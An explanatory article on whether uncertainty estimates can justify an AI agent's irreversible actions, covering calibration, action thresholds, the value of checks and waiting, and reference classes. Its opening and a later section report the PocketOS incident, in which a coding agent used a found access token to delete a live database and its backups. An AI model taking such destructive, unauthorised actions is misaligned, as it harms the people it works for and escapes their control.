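# Whether uncertainty estimates can justify acting on a model's individual output

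## What does an uncertainty estimate say about a model's output?

An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Many AI models attach one to their answers or to the actions they propose. It can be a percentage, a range of values, a spread of differing answers, or a note of how much data supports the answer. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers design these estimates to help people, and increasingly other programs, decide which outputs to accept and which to check first. That decision is harder when it concerns a single output and the result of a mistake can't be undone.

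Suppose an AI agent (a language model with tools to run commands and change files) is cleaning up a company's cloud account. It finds a storage volume (a virtual disk) with no recent traffic and classifies it as unused. The agent proposes to delete the volume, which has no backup, and reports 99.9% confidence that the deletion is right.

Something similar happened to PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume that held the company's live database and its backups.

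In the invented case, which is simpler, the agent's 99.9% confidence makes it easy to confuse three questions. The first is whether the volume is unused, which depends on the company's systems and not on the agent's confidence. The second is how sure the agent is, which is a fact about the agent. The third is whether anyone should let the deletion go ahead, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what could be done first, such as copying the volume to cheap storage.

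The estimate justifies the deletion if it makes deleting reasonable given what the decision-maker knows at the time, even if the deletion turns out badly. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A model estimates some quantity for a patient, and a clinician will give a drug if the quantity exceeds a limit. If the clinician has only a prediction above the limit, they can conclude only that the quantity has a more than 50% probability of exceeding it. With an interval that contains the true value with 95% probability, the clinician can decide better. If the whole interval is above the limit, treatment is reasonable, though a few patients treated on this basis will not have needed the drug. If the limit falls inside the interval, the clinician can measure again.

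As Harris and colleagues also point out, if the interval in this example is labelled 95% but warrants only 80% confidence, the clinician will be more confident than they should be. The clinician therefore also needs a reason to trust the label. A lucky outcome doesn't justify an action. PocketOS got its data back, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported, but that didn't make the deletion any more reasonable.

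### The forms an estimate can take

A confidence score is an uncertainty estimate given as a single number, which the user reads as the probability that the output is right. For the storage volume, the score is 0.999. It may come from the model's internal probabilities or from a sentence the model writes about itself. Either way, this one number has to reflect every doubt about the volume.

Statisticians call a distribution over the possible values of a probability a second-order distribution. A developer might approximate one by training ten versions of the model from different random starting points and putting the same question to each. Suppose all ten put the probability that the volume is unused at 0.999. If nine instead put it at 0.9999 and one at 0.991, the average would still be about 0.999, but one version would give almost a 1% chance that the deletion would destroy live data. *Aleatoric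 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) borrows an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can have a best estimate of 20% and be very unsure of it for lack of data.

An evidential representation gives both a probability and the amount of evidence behind it. The agent might report a 0.999 probability that a volume is unused because 99,900 of 100,000 comparable volumes turned out to be unused. It might also report 0.999 based on a default assumption about quiet volumes and almost no observations. A confidence score would be 99.9% in both cases.

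An uncertainty estimate can also be a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. For the storage volume, the set might contain only "unused", or both "unused" and "in use".

The form of uncertainty estimate a decision-maker needs depends partly on their goal. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, compares two decision-makers who know how their environment behaves. One wants the best result on average and needs the probabilities of the possible states of the world. The other wants a result they can count on with, say, 95% probability, and loses nothing by planning for the worst case in a well-chosen prediction set.

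### Calibration and discrimination

A user cannot judge from a model's accuracy alone whether to trust a particular output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, only that model's user knows which outputs to check.

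Confidence scores are *calibrated* when a fraction p of all outputs with confidence p are right. They *discriminate* well when right outputs get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The table shows the scores that three methods might give to ten invented outputs, seven of which are right.

| Output | Right? | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
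| 1 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 6 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 7 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 8 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 9 | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated on these outputs, since it always gives 0.70 and seven of the ten are right, but it is useless for picking out the three errors. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, warns of this combination. Method B separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly, but its scores are badly off as probabilities, since none of the outputs it scores at 0.95 is right. Method C is calibrated at both of its levels (four out of five right at 0.80, three out of five at 0.60) but only roughly separates right outputs from wrong ones.

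Researchers usually sum up such tables with three measures:

- **Expected calibration error:** group outputs with similar scores, take the gap between average score and share right in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.
- **Brier score:** the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0, so that lower is better.
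- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that a randomly drawn right output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. If you draw one right and one wrong prediction and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win. It is 0.5 for method A, the same as a coin toss, 1 for method B, and about 0.62 for method C.

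The other two measures rank the methods differently. A and C both have an expected calibration error of zero. For B, seven outputs are off by 0.01 and three by 0.95, which gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29. This figure depends slightly on how the scores are grouped, and falls to 0.28 if all ten are in one group. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can reduce this error to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as method A does. The Brier score is harder to game because it reaches its minimum only when the scores match the true frequencies. The Brier score is 0.21 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.20 for C.

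Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful than calibration for deployment, because it doesn't take into account what the scores mean. This seems to undervalue a method like B. A developer with enough past outputs could find that a score of 0.95 from B means "almost certainly wrong" and relabel the scores, and Harris and colleagues describe several standard ways to do so. Relabelling can't make A's scores distinguish between outputs, since they are all the same. But a user who sees only B's 0.95, without knowing the method's history, would be better off with A.

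If the 99.9% score for the storage volume is calibrated, about one in a thousand outputs with that score is wrong. This is a claim about those outputs as a group, and a user can rely on it only if somebody has checked the calibration. Developers seldom publish such checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They say they may have missed isolated cases.

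### Chance and ignorance

A 50% score can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data about the same inputs would not remove it. Even the best possible model of a fair coin gives 50% for heads. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili would also give each answer 50%, but checking a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

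The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and chance matters to a decision when the choice can be postponed. It may not matter when one has to choose on the spot, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way. If the agent is unsure whether the storage volume is in use today, its uncertainty is epistemic because the answer is already fixed, and looking at the files might resolve it. But whether anyone will want those files next year depends partly on chance, which inspecting the volume can't settle.

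The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the available information. An abandoned storage volume and a disaster archive that nobody has needed yet may have identical traffic, so the difference between them looks random when traffic is the only data. That difference may become predictable if the data also include the name of the team that owns each volume.

More training data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction in which all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, fixes the label in a second region. Given the training data, the probability that this label is 1 is 50%. A million more examples from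 the first region would leave it at 50%, but a single example from the second would reveal the bit. The uncertainty about the second region is entirely epistemic, which is why the definition above includes the words "or better". Similarly, an agent that has learned from many test volumes may learn nothing about a live one by seeing more test volumes.

### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can reasonably undo its effects. Most chatbot errors are reversible because the reader can notice a false statement and discard it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with an agent that has tools, whose errors change the state of a system, and where an early change can limit which corrections are possible later.

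Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, sort an agent's actions into four classes: read-only, reversible, compensable (for example, a payment that a refund can offset) and irreversible. They argue that a rule based only on uncertainty treats two actions with a 20% chance of error alike, even if one is a search that the agent can easily repeat and the other is a transfer that nobody can recall.

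Zhang and colleagues compared rules for assigning safeguards in a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each. Under a rule that reserved safeguards for the least certain actions, 14.75% of tasks had at least one seriously harmful error. Under a rule that also weighed consequences and reversibility, with the same safeguards available and the same amount of computation, 7.02% did. When they restricted this second rule to one kind of check for every action, the figure rose to 15.53%, so most of the gain came from fitting the safeguard to the kind of action. They assumed rather than measured how well each safeguard works, so the figures can be used to rank the rules but not to predict harm in real use.

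Four classes are a simplification, though, and real actions fall on a scale, as the PocketOS deletion shows. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command straight to Railway's API. Until that week, deletions through the API took effect at once and could not be undone, while deletions through Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both routes.

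Even the deletion without an undo turned out to be recoverable. Railway at first indicated that it could not restore the data, according to Tom's Hardware, and then restored it, apparently in full. Whether the command could be undone depended on the route it took and on what the provider could salvage, which the agent presumably knew nothing about. A recovery can also involve lost business and engineers' time, and if those losses are large enough, "reversible" is no longer the right word. Deleting the invented volume would be close to irreversible because it has no backup, but how close depends on its contents, since a team can regenerate some files in an afternoon and can never replace others.

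Actions that are hard to undo seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single commands issued by agents) from customers' traffic. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 commands. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. It is debatable whether this belongs in the same category as deleting a disk, since a second email can often correct a mistake in the first.

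## How sure must one be before an action that cannot be undone?

Whether a 99.9% score is high enough to delete the storage volume depends on what the company gains if the volume is unused and what it loses if the volume is in use. Suppose a correct deletion gains B, a wrong one loses L, and leaving the volume alone changes nothing. If the deletion is right with probability p, its expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is pB − (1 − p)L. Leaving the volume alone has an expected value of zero, so deleting is better on average when

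p > L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain, 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain. The threshold stays below 1 however large the loss, so this rule never forbids an action outright.

If deleting an unused volume saves $100 in storage fees and deleting live data costs $100,000, the threshold is about 0.999001, and the agent's 99.9% falls just short of it. The expected gain is $99.90 and the expected loss is $100, so the company loses ten cents on average. With a score of 99.8% it would lose about $100, and with 99.95% it would gain about $50. Equivalently, the company can accept an error rate of up to B/(L + B), or about one wrong deletion in 1,000.

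Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a rule of this kind for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. A rejected input usually goes to a person, so rejecting more inputs prevents errors but also creates work, some of it on inputs the system would have classified correctly. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the best classifier in Chow's model abstains when classifying has a higher expected loss than rejecting. In the storage case, leaving the volume alone is worse than a correct deletion by B, and a wrong deletion is worse than a correct one by L + B. The agent should therefore abstain when (1 − p)(L + B) is more than B, which gives the same threshold.

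Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and H is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. This is the threshold derived above, with H in place of L.

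The numbers that go into the formula are easy to get wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the same consideration must not enter both the probability and the payoffs. If the company lowers L because nobody may ever ask for the lost files, it can't also count those cases as correct deletions. They also add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A company that minds losing data twice as much as losing the equivalent money would double L, which raises the threshold to about 0.9995. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice.

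The probability can be wrong too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and a threshold near 1 leaves little room for such errors. If one in 500 volumes with a score of 99.95% is in use, the company loses about $100 per deletion on average, instead of gaining about $50 as expected.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent can pay $5 for an inspection of the files that always reveals whether the volume is in use, and then deletes the volume only if it is unused. On average this is worth pB − 5, compared with pB − (1 − p)L for deleting at once. Both expressions include pB because the agent deletes an unused volume either way. Inspecting first is therefore better when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is more than $5, which is true when p is below 0.99995.

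If no inspection were available, the company could accept one wrong deletion in 1,000. Having a cheap inspection available makes the standard for deleting unchecked about twenty times as strict, so the agent should do so only if the error rate is below one in 20,000. At the agent's 99.9% confidence, checking first is worth $94.90 on average.

If p is below 0.05, pB is less than $5, so the inspection isn't worth its $5 cost because the agent will almost certainly have to leave the volume alone. Pauker and Kassirer described the same pattern for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result. For the storage volume, these thresholds are 0.05 and 0.99995,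 so the agent should inspect in nearly every case it is likely to meet.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that when a check can be wrong, the best choice can shift from acting, to checking first, to abstaining without a check as the harm from an error grows. In their example, an agent has stored a shipping address for sixty days and has a confidence of 0.72 in it. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there unchecked, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, even though nothing about the address has changed.

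The same pattern holds in the storage case. Suppose p is still 0.999 and the $5 inspection gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not the volume is in use. The agent should delete at once if a mistake would cost less than about $6,060, and inspect first if it would cost between that and about $9.4 million. If it would cost more, the agent should leave the volume alone without inspecting it, because one volume in 100,000 would be in use and still pass the inspection, and the expected loss from that risk would outweigh the savings from deleting.

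A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does. If the agent will delete the volume whatever the inspection shows, the $5 is wasted. Wang and colleagues built a gate that chooses checks on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents with tools. The gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed checking policy with the same inputs, and the rate of harm was about the same (7.0% against 6.8%). *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares four options by predicted value: asking the user, searching for information, acting reversibly and acting irreversibly.

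Most checks take only time or money, but some do damage. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in simulated worlds where looking can remove an option, so an observation sometimes has negative value. An engineer who starts up a failing disk to see what is on it may destroy files that were still readable.

The company can also lower L by copying the volume to cheap storage before deleting it. Suppose the copy costs $5 and restoring it after a mistake would cost $200. The threshold then falls to about 0.68. At the agent's 99.9%, copying and then deleting is worth $94.70 on average, almost as much as the perfect inspection.

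### Waiting for information

Sometimes the company doesn't need to buy information because it will arrive anyway. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what this means for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Developing the land is irreversible, and its value as wilderness becomes clearer with time, so preserving it for now lets people use what they learn later to decide whether to develop it. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open until the information arrives *quasi-option value*.

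Suppose the agent's score for the storage volume is 99.95%, which is above the action threshold, and that there is no inspection to buy. In a month, the company will finish an audit that shows which volumes are in use. Waiting for it uses up $10 of the $100 in savings. The company has three options:

- **Delete now:** 0.9995 × $100 − 0.0005 × $100,000 = $49.95.
- **Never delete:** $0.
- **Wait for the audit, then delete if the volume is unused:** 0.9995 × $90 = $89.96.

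The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines this value as the expected value of waiting minus that of the best immediate commitment. Here it is about $40, so the company should wait even though p is above the threshold, and even if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result. Waiting remains better until the delay uses up about $50 of the savings.

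The $40 depends on both the audit and the deletion being irreversible. If the company cancelled the audit, waiting would lose it $10. If it could restore a deleted volume for free, it would do best to delete the volume now and restore it if the audit revealed a mistake.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that the value of keeping the choice open is never negative. Someone who chooses after learning the facts can pick whatever they would have chosen beforehand or switch to a better action, so on average they do at least as well. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left this value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. Acting immediately can still be better when the losses from delay exceed the value of the information.

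Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assume the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Sometimes people learn only by acting. An engineer might find out who uses a volume by disconnecting it for a week and waiting for complaints. This is sensible because the engineer can reconnect the volume.

The importance of quasi-option value varies from case to case. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly. Similarly, a company that has estimated L at $100,000 when the true figure is $1 million should correct that error before it calculates the value of waiting.

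Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter notes that governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that happens while they wait. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets out this trade-off in a simple model, where acting now is better than waiting for a clearer signal if the irreversible harm from delay is large enough. It also reports that in realistic climate models the harm from delay typically outweighs the value of waiting.

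An agent can face the same problem. Suppose the storage system is almost full, and a service that customers use will fail within minutes, at a cost of $20,000, unless the agent frees some space. The agent has no time to inspect the volume. Compared with doing nothing, deleting an unused volume is now better by $20,100, and deleting one that is in use is worse by only $80,000, so the action threshold falls from 0.999 to about 0.80. The threshold rule still applies, but B and L must be measured relative to not acting, as in Pauker and Kassirer's formula.

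### How much evidence a threshold requires

The company can check whether the error rate is as low as the score implies by looking at the agent's record on past deletions with the same score. If the true error rate is e, the probability of n deletions without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × e is about 3. After n deletions without a mistake, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided n is above 30.

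By this rule, the company would need about 3,000 deletions without a mistake to bound the error rate at 0.001, and about 60,000 to bound it at 0.00005, the error rate at which the agent could skip the $5 inspection. A single mistake among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.0016. About 8,000 commands in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Even if all of them had been right and were similar enough to pool, they would bound the error rate only at about 0.0004.

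In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests designed to elicit harmful outputs from AI models. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without producing one. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

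These counts are valid only if the trials are independent. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a test provides only about 29% of the information its size suggests. Similarly clustered, 3,000 deletions would be equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones. Kaur also shows that a clean test record puts no limit on the error rate in real use unless the test cases resemble the real ones in the ways that matter. An agent that was right about every test volume could still be wrong about every live one. Engineers who need much lower failure rates than these therefore don't rely on trials alone.

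A 95% bound is deliberately cautious. Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that have not appeared in any trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make them look more common than they are. The threshold rule instead requires the average error rate given everything the decision-maker knows.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that a cautious bound on a test's errors can make an illness look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Setting the test's false-positive rate at the cautious rule-of-three bound gives a 1.8% probability that Casey had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues combined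 the data with experts' advice and estimated an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which gives a probability of 5.3%.

For the storage volume, suppose the company starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean deletions, its average estimate of the error rate is 1/(n + 2). About 1,000 clean deletions would then justify deleting when no inspection is available, and about 20,000 would justify skipping an available inspection. These figures are a third of those from the rule of three. But Winkler and colleagues warn that when the record contains no errors, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common assumption would halve both figures again. A company deciding for itself can reasonably use the average if it states its starting assumption. If it has to convince a customer or regulator who might start from a different assumption,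 the rule-of-three bound is the better figure to report.

### When the best average is not enough

The threshold rule gives the best result on average, which suits a company that makes thousands of similar decisions and can absorb an occasional loss. It suits a company less well if one wrong deletion would bankrupt the company before it could benefit from later savings. Such a company could set L higher than the dollar cost of a wrong deletion. It could also assess the bad outcomes directly, using two measures that Simeone defines.

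*Value-at-risk* at the 5% level is the best result a decision-maker can count on with at least 95% probability. *Conditional value-at-risk* at the 5% level is the average result over the worst 5% of cases. The table applies both measures to the storage volume, with p at 0.999 and an inspection that is always right.

| Option | Average | Value-at-risk (5%) | Conditional value-at-risk (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
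| Delete at once | −$0.10 | $100 | −$1,902 |
| Inspect, then delete if unused | $94.90 | $95 | $93 |
| Leave the volume alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Deleting at once looks like the best option by value-at-risk at the 5% level, which is the result it reaches or exceeds in 95% of cases. A mistake happens in only 0.1% of cases, so it doesn't affect this figure, which would still be $100 if a mistake cost $100 million. A decision-maker who plans for the worst case in a 95% prediction set can also miss the mistake, because if the set contains only "unused", its worst case is a successful deletion. A stricter level of 0.05% would reflect the mistake, giving a value-at-risk of −$100,000 for deleting at once.

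As Simeone explains, value-at-risk limits how often an action fails but does not measure how bad the failure is. Conditional value-at-risk does reflect the size of the loss. One in fifty of the worst 5% of cases is a wrong deletion, which brings the average for those cases, the conditional value-at-risk, down to −$1,902. Simeone also shows that this figure equals the worst average that could result if each outcome were up to twenty times as likely as stated, so it is useful to someone who suspects that the agent's 99.9% might really be 98%. Deleting at once would have a positive conditional value-at-risk at the 5% level only if the stated error rate were below about one in 20,000.

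## Does a calibrated probability tell us anything about this one case?

The calculations for the storage volume treated the agent's 99.9% as the probability that this particular volume is unused. But calibration describes only the whole group of volumes with that score, and volumes within the group can differ greatly.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting 100 volumes and gives each deletion a score of 0.9. Eighty of the volumes are certain to be unused. Each of the other 20 has a one-half chance of being unused, so about ten of them are. About 90 of the 100 deletions are therefore right, and the score is calibrated. Suppose also that a correct deletion gains $100 and a wrong one loses $400, which puts the action threshold at 0.8.

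| Volumes | Number | Chance of being unused | Expected result of deleting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 80 | 1.0 | $8,000 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 0.5 | −$3,000 |
| All | 100 | 0.9 on average | $5,000 |

The score of 0.9 is above the threshold, so an engineer following the threshold rule would delete all 100 volumes. Deleting the 20 doubtful ones is a mistake, because their chance of being unused is well below 0.8. An engineer who could tell the two kinds apart would delete only the other 80, but that is impossible from the score alone, because both kinds have the same score.

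### What the score is enough for

Even so, someone who sees only a calibrated prediction can't do better on average than by acting on it. Zhao, Kim and colleagues prove a version of this result in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), and Simeone gives a short proof.

Let a prediction q assign a probability q(s) to each possible state s, such as "unused" or "in use". Let u(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. The proof has three steps:

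1. A policy that sees only the prediction has to treat every case with prediction q in the same way.
2. Among those cases, calibration means that each state s occurs with frequency q(s). The average result of action a over them is therefore the sum of q(s) × u(s, a) over all states.
3. Acting on the prediction means choosing the action that makes this sum largest. No other policy of this kind does better on the cases with prediction q, and since that is true for every q, none does better overall.

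By the same reasoning, the decision-maker can calculate the average result in advance. At a score of 0.9, a deletion is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400, or $50, on average, and 100 deletions bring in about $5,000.

This result guarantees very little about a single observation. It doesn't imply that the volume has a 90% chance of being unused given everything the company could find out, or that deleting it is the right choice for a volume of its kind. It also doesn't cover policies that use more information. Sorting the 100 volumes correctly would raise the total from $5,000 to $8,000, so a check that distinguished the two kinds would be worth up to $30 per volume.

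The result also doesn't require the predictions to be informative. As Simeone notes, it holds even for a calibrated model that gives every case the same score, as method A did, although a policy that sees only that score can't respond to anything about the case. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't apply to individual decisions, only to the average over cases drawn at random from a population.

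### Which group should the probability come from?

A single volume belongs to many groups. Suppose the company's records show that 99.9% of volumes with no recent traffic were unused. Among quiet volumes created by a test script, the figure is 99.99%, and among quiet volumes owned by the disaster-recovery team it is 98%. This volume fits all three descriptions. If deleting an unused volume gains the company $100 and deleting one in use loses it $100,000, deletion is worthwhile only when the probability that the volume is unused exceeds about 99.9001%. The company should therefore delete the volume if it uses the test-script figure and keep it if it uses either of the others.

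Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who named it, recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. That advice may not help here, because neither the test-script group nor the disaster-recovery group contains the other, and the company may never have seen another volume that belongs to both. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies have the problem too. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) notes that for these people the problem returns when they choose a starting assumption.

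In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. A statistician could estimate this risk from the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. Dawid regards such estimates as very useful, but they depend on which characteristics the statistician chose and may leave out something important that people know about Sam.

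Adding more characteristics doesn't settle the matter, because the number of people who match Sam shrinks until only Sam is left, and there is little evidence that the death rate stabilizes along the way. Dawid points out that even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might push the probability to 0 or 1.

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for individual cases and testing them against groups. Ordinary calibration is a weak test. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every evening passes, but fails when tested only on the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. The strictest version allows any selection of days that uses only information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

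Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this strict kind, their probabilities must converge as the number of cases increases. This comes close to giving each case a correct probability, but only in the limit. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of days and still pass, so the tests don't determine the probability for any single day. Also, no forecasting method can guarantee a pass for every possible sequence of weather.

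The correct probability also depends on what information the forecaster has. If a forecaster with basic data gives 40% on some set of days, a better-informed forecaster may give anything from 0 to 100% on each of those days, but the average will be 40%. The 0.9 in the first example is likewise an average over volumes at 1.0 and volumes at 0.5.

Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available, but he accepts that someone might deliberately use less of it, because probabilities based on a few simple characteristics are easier to test. When the action is irreversible, this leaves the company with an uncomfortable choice between a well-tested probability for quiet volumes in general and a poorly tested one for volumes much like this one.

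### Testing a model on many groups

One partial fix is to require calibration in many groups at once. A model is *multicalibrated* for a chosen list of possibly overlapping groups if its scores are calibrated within every one. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018.

Suppose that the 20 doubtful volumes in the first example all belong to the disaster-recovery team, and that this team is on the list. A developer then carries out these steps:

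1. Compare the average score in the group with the share of its outputs that were right. Here the score is 0.9 and the share is 0.5.
2. Shift the group's scores by the difference, from 0.9 to 0.5.
3. Repeat for the other groups and score levels until no large differences remain.

Each correction makes the model more accurate. Roth and colleagues show that it lowers the Brier score by the group's share of all cases times the square of the shift. Here the reduction is 0.2 × 0.4², or 0.032, so the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.058. The 20 volumes now have scores below the action threshold, so the agent leaves them alone.

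The repair works only for groups that someone has listed and that contain enough cases. If the disaster-recovery team owns 1% of the volumes, the company would need about 300,000 deletions overall to collect the 3,000 error-free ones that the rule of three requires for an error rate of 0.001. Multicalibration also doesn't determine the probability for each individual case, because two models can both be calibrated on the same long list of groups and still disagree widely about many of the cases.

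Zhao and colleagues introduced *decision calibration*, which defines calibration in terms of the decisions people will make with the predictions. A model is decision-calibrated for a set of decision-makers if each of them can correctly calculate, from the predictions alone, the average loss from any decision rule that any of them uses.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of confidence scores is the special case in which a decision-maker either gives the model's top answer or says "I don't know", as in Chow's model, and all wrong answers carry the same loss. Calibrated confidence scores may not be enough when some errors are worse than others. An agent might be 90% confident that a volume is unused, with the other 10% divided between "old logs" and "customer database". The expected loss from deleting the volume depends on that division, which the 90% figure doesn't include.

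Calibrating the full set of probabilities would solve this, but the data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues show that if decision-makers choose among a limited number of actions, a developer can achieve approximate decision calibration with an amount of data that grows only polynomially. In their tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects, the method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. The guarantee is still about average losses.

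### Making two models agree

Several models can fit the data equally well and still recommend opposite actions. A person facing a serious decision might reasonably ask why anyone should act on one model rather than another. Roth and colleagues answer with a procedure that uses the disagreement to improve the models.

The two sides first choose how large a difference between predictions matters, ε, and what share of cases may still differ by that much at the end, α. They also need fresh data that neither model trained on. The procedure then goes as follows:

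1. Find all the cases in which the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of all cases, stop.
2. Divide these cases into those where model A gives the higher probability and those where model B does. At least one of the two sets contains half of the disagreements or more.
3. In that set, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε. The observed frequency can't be close to both, so at least one model is wrong by at least ε/2 on average.
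4. Correct the model and set with the largest error, weighted by the size of the set, by shifting the model's predictions there to match the observed frequency. Then start again.

Every correction lowers the Brier score of one model by at least a fixed amount. Since a Brier score can't go below zero, the procedure has to stop, and it can stop only when the models mostly agree.

In the 100-volume example, ε and α are both 0.1. Model A gives every volume a probability of 0.9, while model B gives the 80 certain ones 0.95 and the 20 doubtful ones 0.7. The models differ by more than 0.1 only on the 20 doubtful volumes, where the observed frequency is 0.5. Model A has the larger error there, so the procedure lowers its prediction to 0.5. The models still differ by 0.2 on these volumes, so the procedure then lowers model B's prediction to 0.5 too.

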